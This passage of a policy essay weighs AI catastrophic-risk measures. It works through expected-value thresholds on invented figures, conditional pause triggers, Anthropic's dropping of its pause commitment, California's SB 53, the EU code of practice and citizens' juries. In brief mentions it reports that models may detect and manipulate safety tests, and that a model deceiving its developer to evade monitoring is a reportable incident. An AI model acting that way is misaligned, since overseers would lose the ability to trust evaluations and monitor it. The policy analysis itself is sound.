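The most common reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government can't avoid probabilities, because its decisions imply them anyway. A simple calculation shows what this means. Suppose a measure costs C, has other benefits worth B, and removes a share r of the risk. If p is the probability of a catastrophe and L is the loss it would cause, the measure is worthwhile when

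p × r × L + B > C, or in other words when p > (C − B)/(r × L)

The table applies this to some invented figures, with a loss of $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output.

| Measure | Cost | Other benefits | Share of risk removed | Worthwhile if the risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting AI models from theft | $1 billion | $1.2 billion | 0.1% | Worthwhile at any risk, even zero |
| Reporting serious accidents | $500 million | None | 0.1% | 0.5% |
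| The same, if it also catches faulty medical software | $500 million | $400 million | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Moratorium on large models | $5 trillion | None | 50% | 10% |

Vera, who puts the risk at 20 percent, and Tom, who puts it at 1 percent, should both support the first three measures. A sceptic who puts it at 0.12 percent should support accident reporting only if it also helps find faulty software. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies like protection against theft, which is worthwhile even if there is no catastrophe to prevent.

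The moratorium is different because its threshold lies between the two estimates. Vera should support it and Tom should oppose it, so a government has to decide whose estimate is closer to the truth. If it accepts the other figures and rejects the moratorium, it is acting as though the risk is below 10 percent, even if nobody has written that down. The implied figure makes this assumption visible but is not evidence for it, so it doesn't meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a justification.

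The other figures can matter as much as the probability. If Vera and Tom also count the people who would never be born, they might set the loss a hundred times higher. The threshold for the moratorium then falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, and even the sceptic should narrowly support it. Someone who regards extinction as infinitely bad would accept any measure that reduces the risk at all. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell is reason enough to believe in God.

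People may also disagree about whether a measure lowers the risk. If Tom thinks a moratorium in one country would let a more careless country take the lead, then r is negative for him and no estimate of the risk would justify the moratorium. Persuading him that the risk is 20 percent would make him oppose it more strongly.

### Agreeing on a trigger in advance

Vera and Tom can postpone their dispute about the moratorium by making a conditional commitment, agreeing in advance on the evidence that would trigger it. If Tom isn't worried about careless rivals and accepts the figures in the table, he would support a moratorium once his estimate reached 10 percent. His estimate is now 1 percent, so he can expect at most a 10 percent chance of seeing evidence that would raise it that far. He probably won't have to act on his promise, and Vera gets conditional support for a measure she couldn't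 get today.

The hard part is choosing evidence that would substantially change the sceptic's estimate. Even the best crux from the adversarial collaboration would have raised the median sceptic's estimate only to 1 percent. On the figures above, that is enough to justify accident reporting but far too low to justify a moratorium. A disaster would persuade more sceptics, but it might come too late. The parties could agree on several triggers, so that a worrying test result leads to outside inspection and only a more serious one leads to a halt.

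They also need to agree on who measures the result and what happens if it is unclear. If evaluators can't rule out a dangerous ability, Vera would want to treat the trigger as met and Tom would want to wait for proof, so the argument about the burden of proof can start again.

Enforcement is also a problem because the party a rule burdens will be tempted to change it just as it starts to matter. A law or contract makes this harder, while the main penalty for breaking a voluntary promise is a loss of reputation.

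### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a dangerous level of ability before it had adequate safeguards. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI.

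Anthropic's promise to pause had an escape clause. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026.

| | Earlier policy | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
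|---|---|---|
| Next trigger for automated AI research | A model could fully automate an entry-level remote researcher's work | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause, unless the escape clause applies | No promise to pause |
| Security against theft by hostile states | Commitment at higher levels of ability | Recommendation for the whole industry |
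| Overall assessment of risk | No regular report | Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* much the same. The company kept its existing safeguards, including filters against weapons-related requests.

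The old triggers also gave Anthropic an incentive not to notice that it had reached them. As Williams and Freund explain, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The new policy weakens this incentive, but it does so by attaching fewer consequences to the declaration.

Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and acknowledges that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. It also writes its own Risk Reports and grades its own progress. Independent review of the reports is required only in narrow circumstances, such as when Anthropic heavily redacts a report on a highly capable model.

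Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also value the new reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. However, a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious, because it would have required a sacrifice. A report that calls the risk too high but defends releasing the model will not have the same effect. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* makes the simpler complaint that Anthropic no longer promises to withhold a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first.

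Anthropic replaced part of the old promise with a different kind of conditional commitment, to adopt stronger safeguards if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. That would solve the collective action problem if the other developers made matching promises and someone could check them. Otherwise, every company could wait for the others, and none would adopt the safeguards.

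Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment is good evidence against relying on one company's promise, because Anthropic could rewrite the policy whenever it liked. The July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions since February. The decision is much weaker evidence against triggers that apply to all developers, since Anthropic's main reason for it was that its competitors had made no such commitment. Those triggers would still need tests that people trust.

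### Two consultations that led to rules

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September and asked a small group of experts for advice. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group. Li had publicly opposed the bill, so its supporters had some reason to worry about the choice of experts.

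The group published a draft in March 2025, invited comments, and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June. The final version added that evidence of AI's contribution to weapons risks and loss of control had grown since the draft. The report recommended ways to get better evidence, including public information about safety, whistleblower protections, reports of harmful incidents, and outside assessments. It took no position on any particular bill.

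Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to a state office. It also protects whistleblowers. It omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement and compulsory audits. Legislators therefore took much of the group's advice but did not require outside assessment.

This is close to the reporting law that Vera and Tom both support, and it settles a case they would have disagreed about. A developer must report when a model deceives it to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The duty doesn't apply if the deception happened in a test designed to bring it out.

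The European Union already had a law, the AI Act, but needed a code of practice to explain how developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, could comply. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the consultation in September 2024, including companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, among them Yoshua Bengio, ran four working groups and wrote the text. They published drafts in November, December and March, and the final code appeared in July 2025, about two months late.

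| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A vetoed bill | A law already in force |
| Who wrote the text | A small group with three leaders | 13 chairs and vice-chairs |
| Who could comment | The public, on one draft | Nearly 1,000 participants, on three drafts |
| Result | Advice that influenced a law | A code that companies can choose to sign |

Early drafts of the EU code required every developer of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft moved this to a list of further risks to consider, but kept weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation on the compulsory list. Specialists in present harms could reasonably see this as a defeat, although the final code still requires developers to look for other serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

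The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model developers had special workshops with the chairs, while civil society had much less access. Some developers were also dissatisfied. Meta refused to sign the code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Complaints from both sides don't prove that the drafters found a fair balance, since one side may have gained much more than the other. A better test would compare each draft with the written submissions to see whose proposals the chairs adopted. This would still miss some of the companies' influence, because developers had shaped the starting point before either consultation began. Williams and Freund note that voluntary frameworks such as Anthropic's served as a foundation for both SB 53 and the EU rules.

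In both consultations, experts could agree that developers should write down how they manage serious risks and report when things go wrong, without having to agree on the probability of a catastrophe. But developers still decide much of what their frameworks contain, so the hardest question, how much risk is acceptable, is still largely theirs to answer.

### What citizens' panels can add

Experts have no special authority on how much risk is acceptable. A citizens' panel, or citizens' jury, is a small group of ordinary people, usually chosen to reflect the population. Its members hear evidence, question experts and deliberate for several days before they make recommendations.

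Sabine van der Veer and colleagues ran two such juries on AI in Britain and reported the results in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021). Each had 18 members and met for five days. The organisers asked jurors to choose between AI systems that made more accurate decisions and systems that could explain their decisions better. The four settings were diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients, selecting job applicants, and deciding which offenders could enter a rehabilitation programme.

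The jurors preferred accuracy to explanations for the two medical decisions, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for the other two. They thought a rejected applicant should be able to learn what to improve, and that people needed explanations to find and correct bias in the system. A single rule for all AI systems would not have reflected this difference.

The juries had only 36 members in total, and the organisers told them how accurate each system was. A panel on catastrophic risk would have no such figure. Organisers could instead ask the panel how long a delay in new medicines it would accept to halve the risk, first assuming Vera's estimate of 20 percent and then Tom's of 1 percent. If the panel accepted the same delay under both assumptions, a government could act without deciding whose estimate was right. If it didn't, the acceptable delay would depend on which estimate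 was right, and the panel would have no better way than the experts to tell.

Organisers would also have to decide how to represent people who aren't born yet, since they can't serve on a jury. Their interests can change the result of the calculation more than any other factor.
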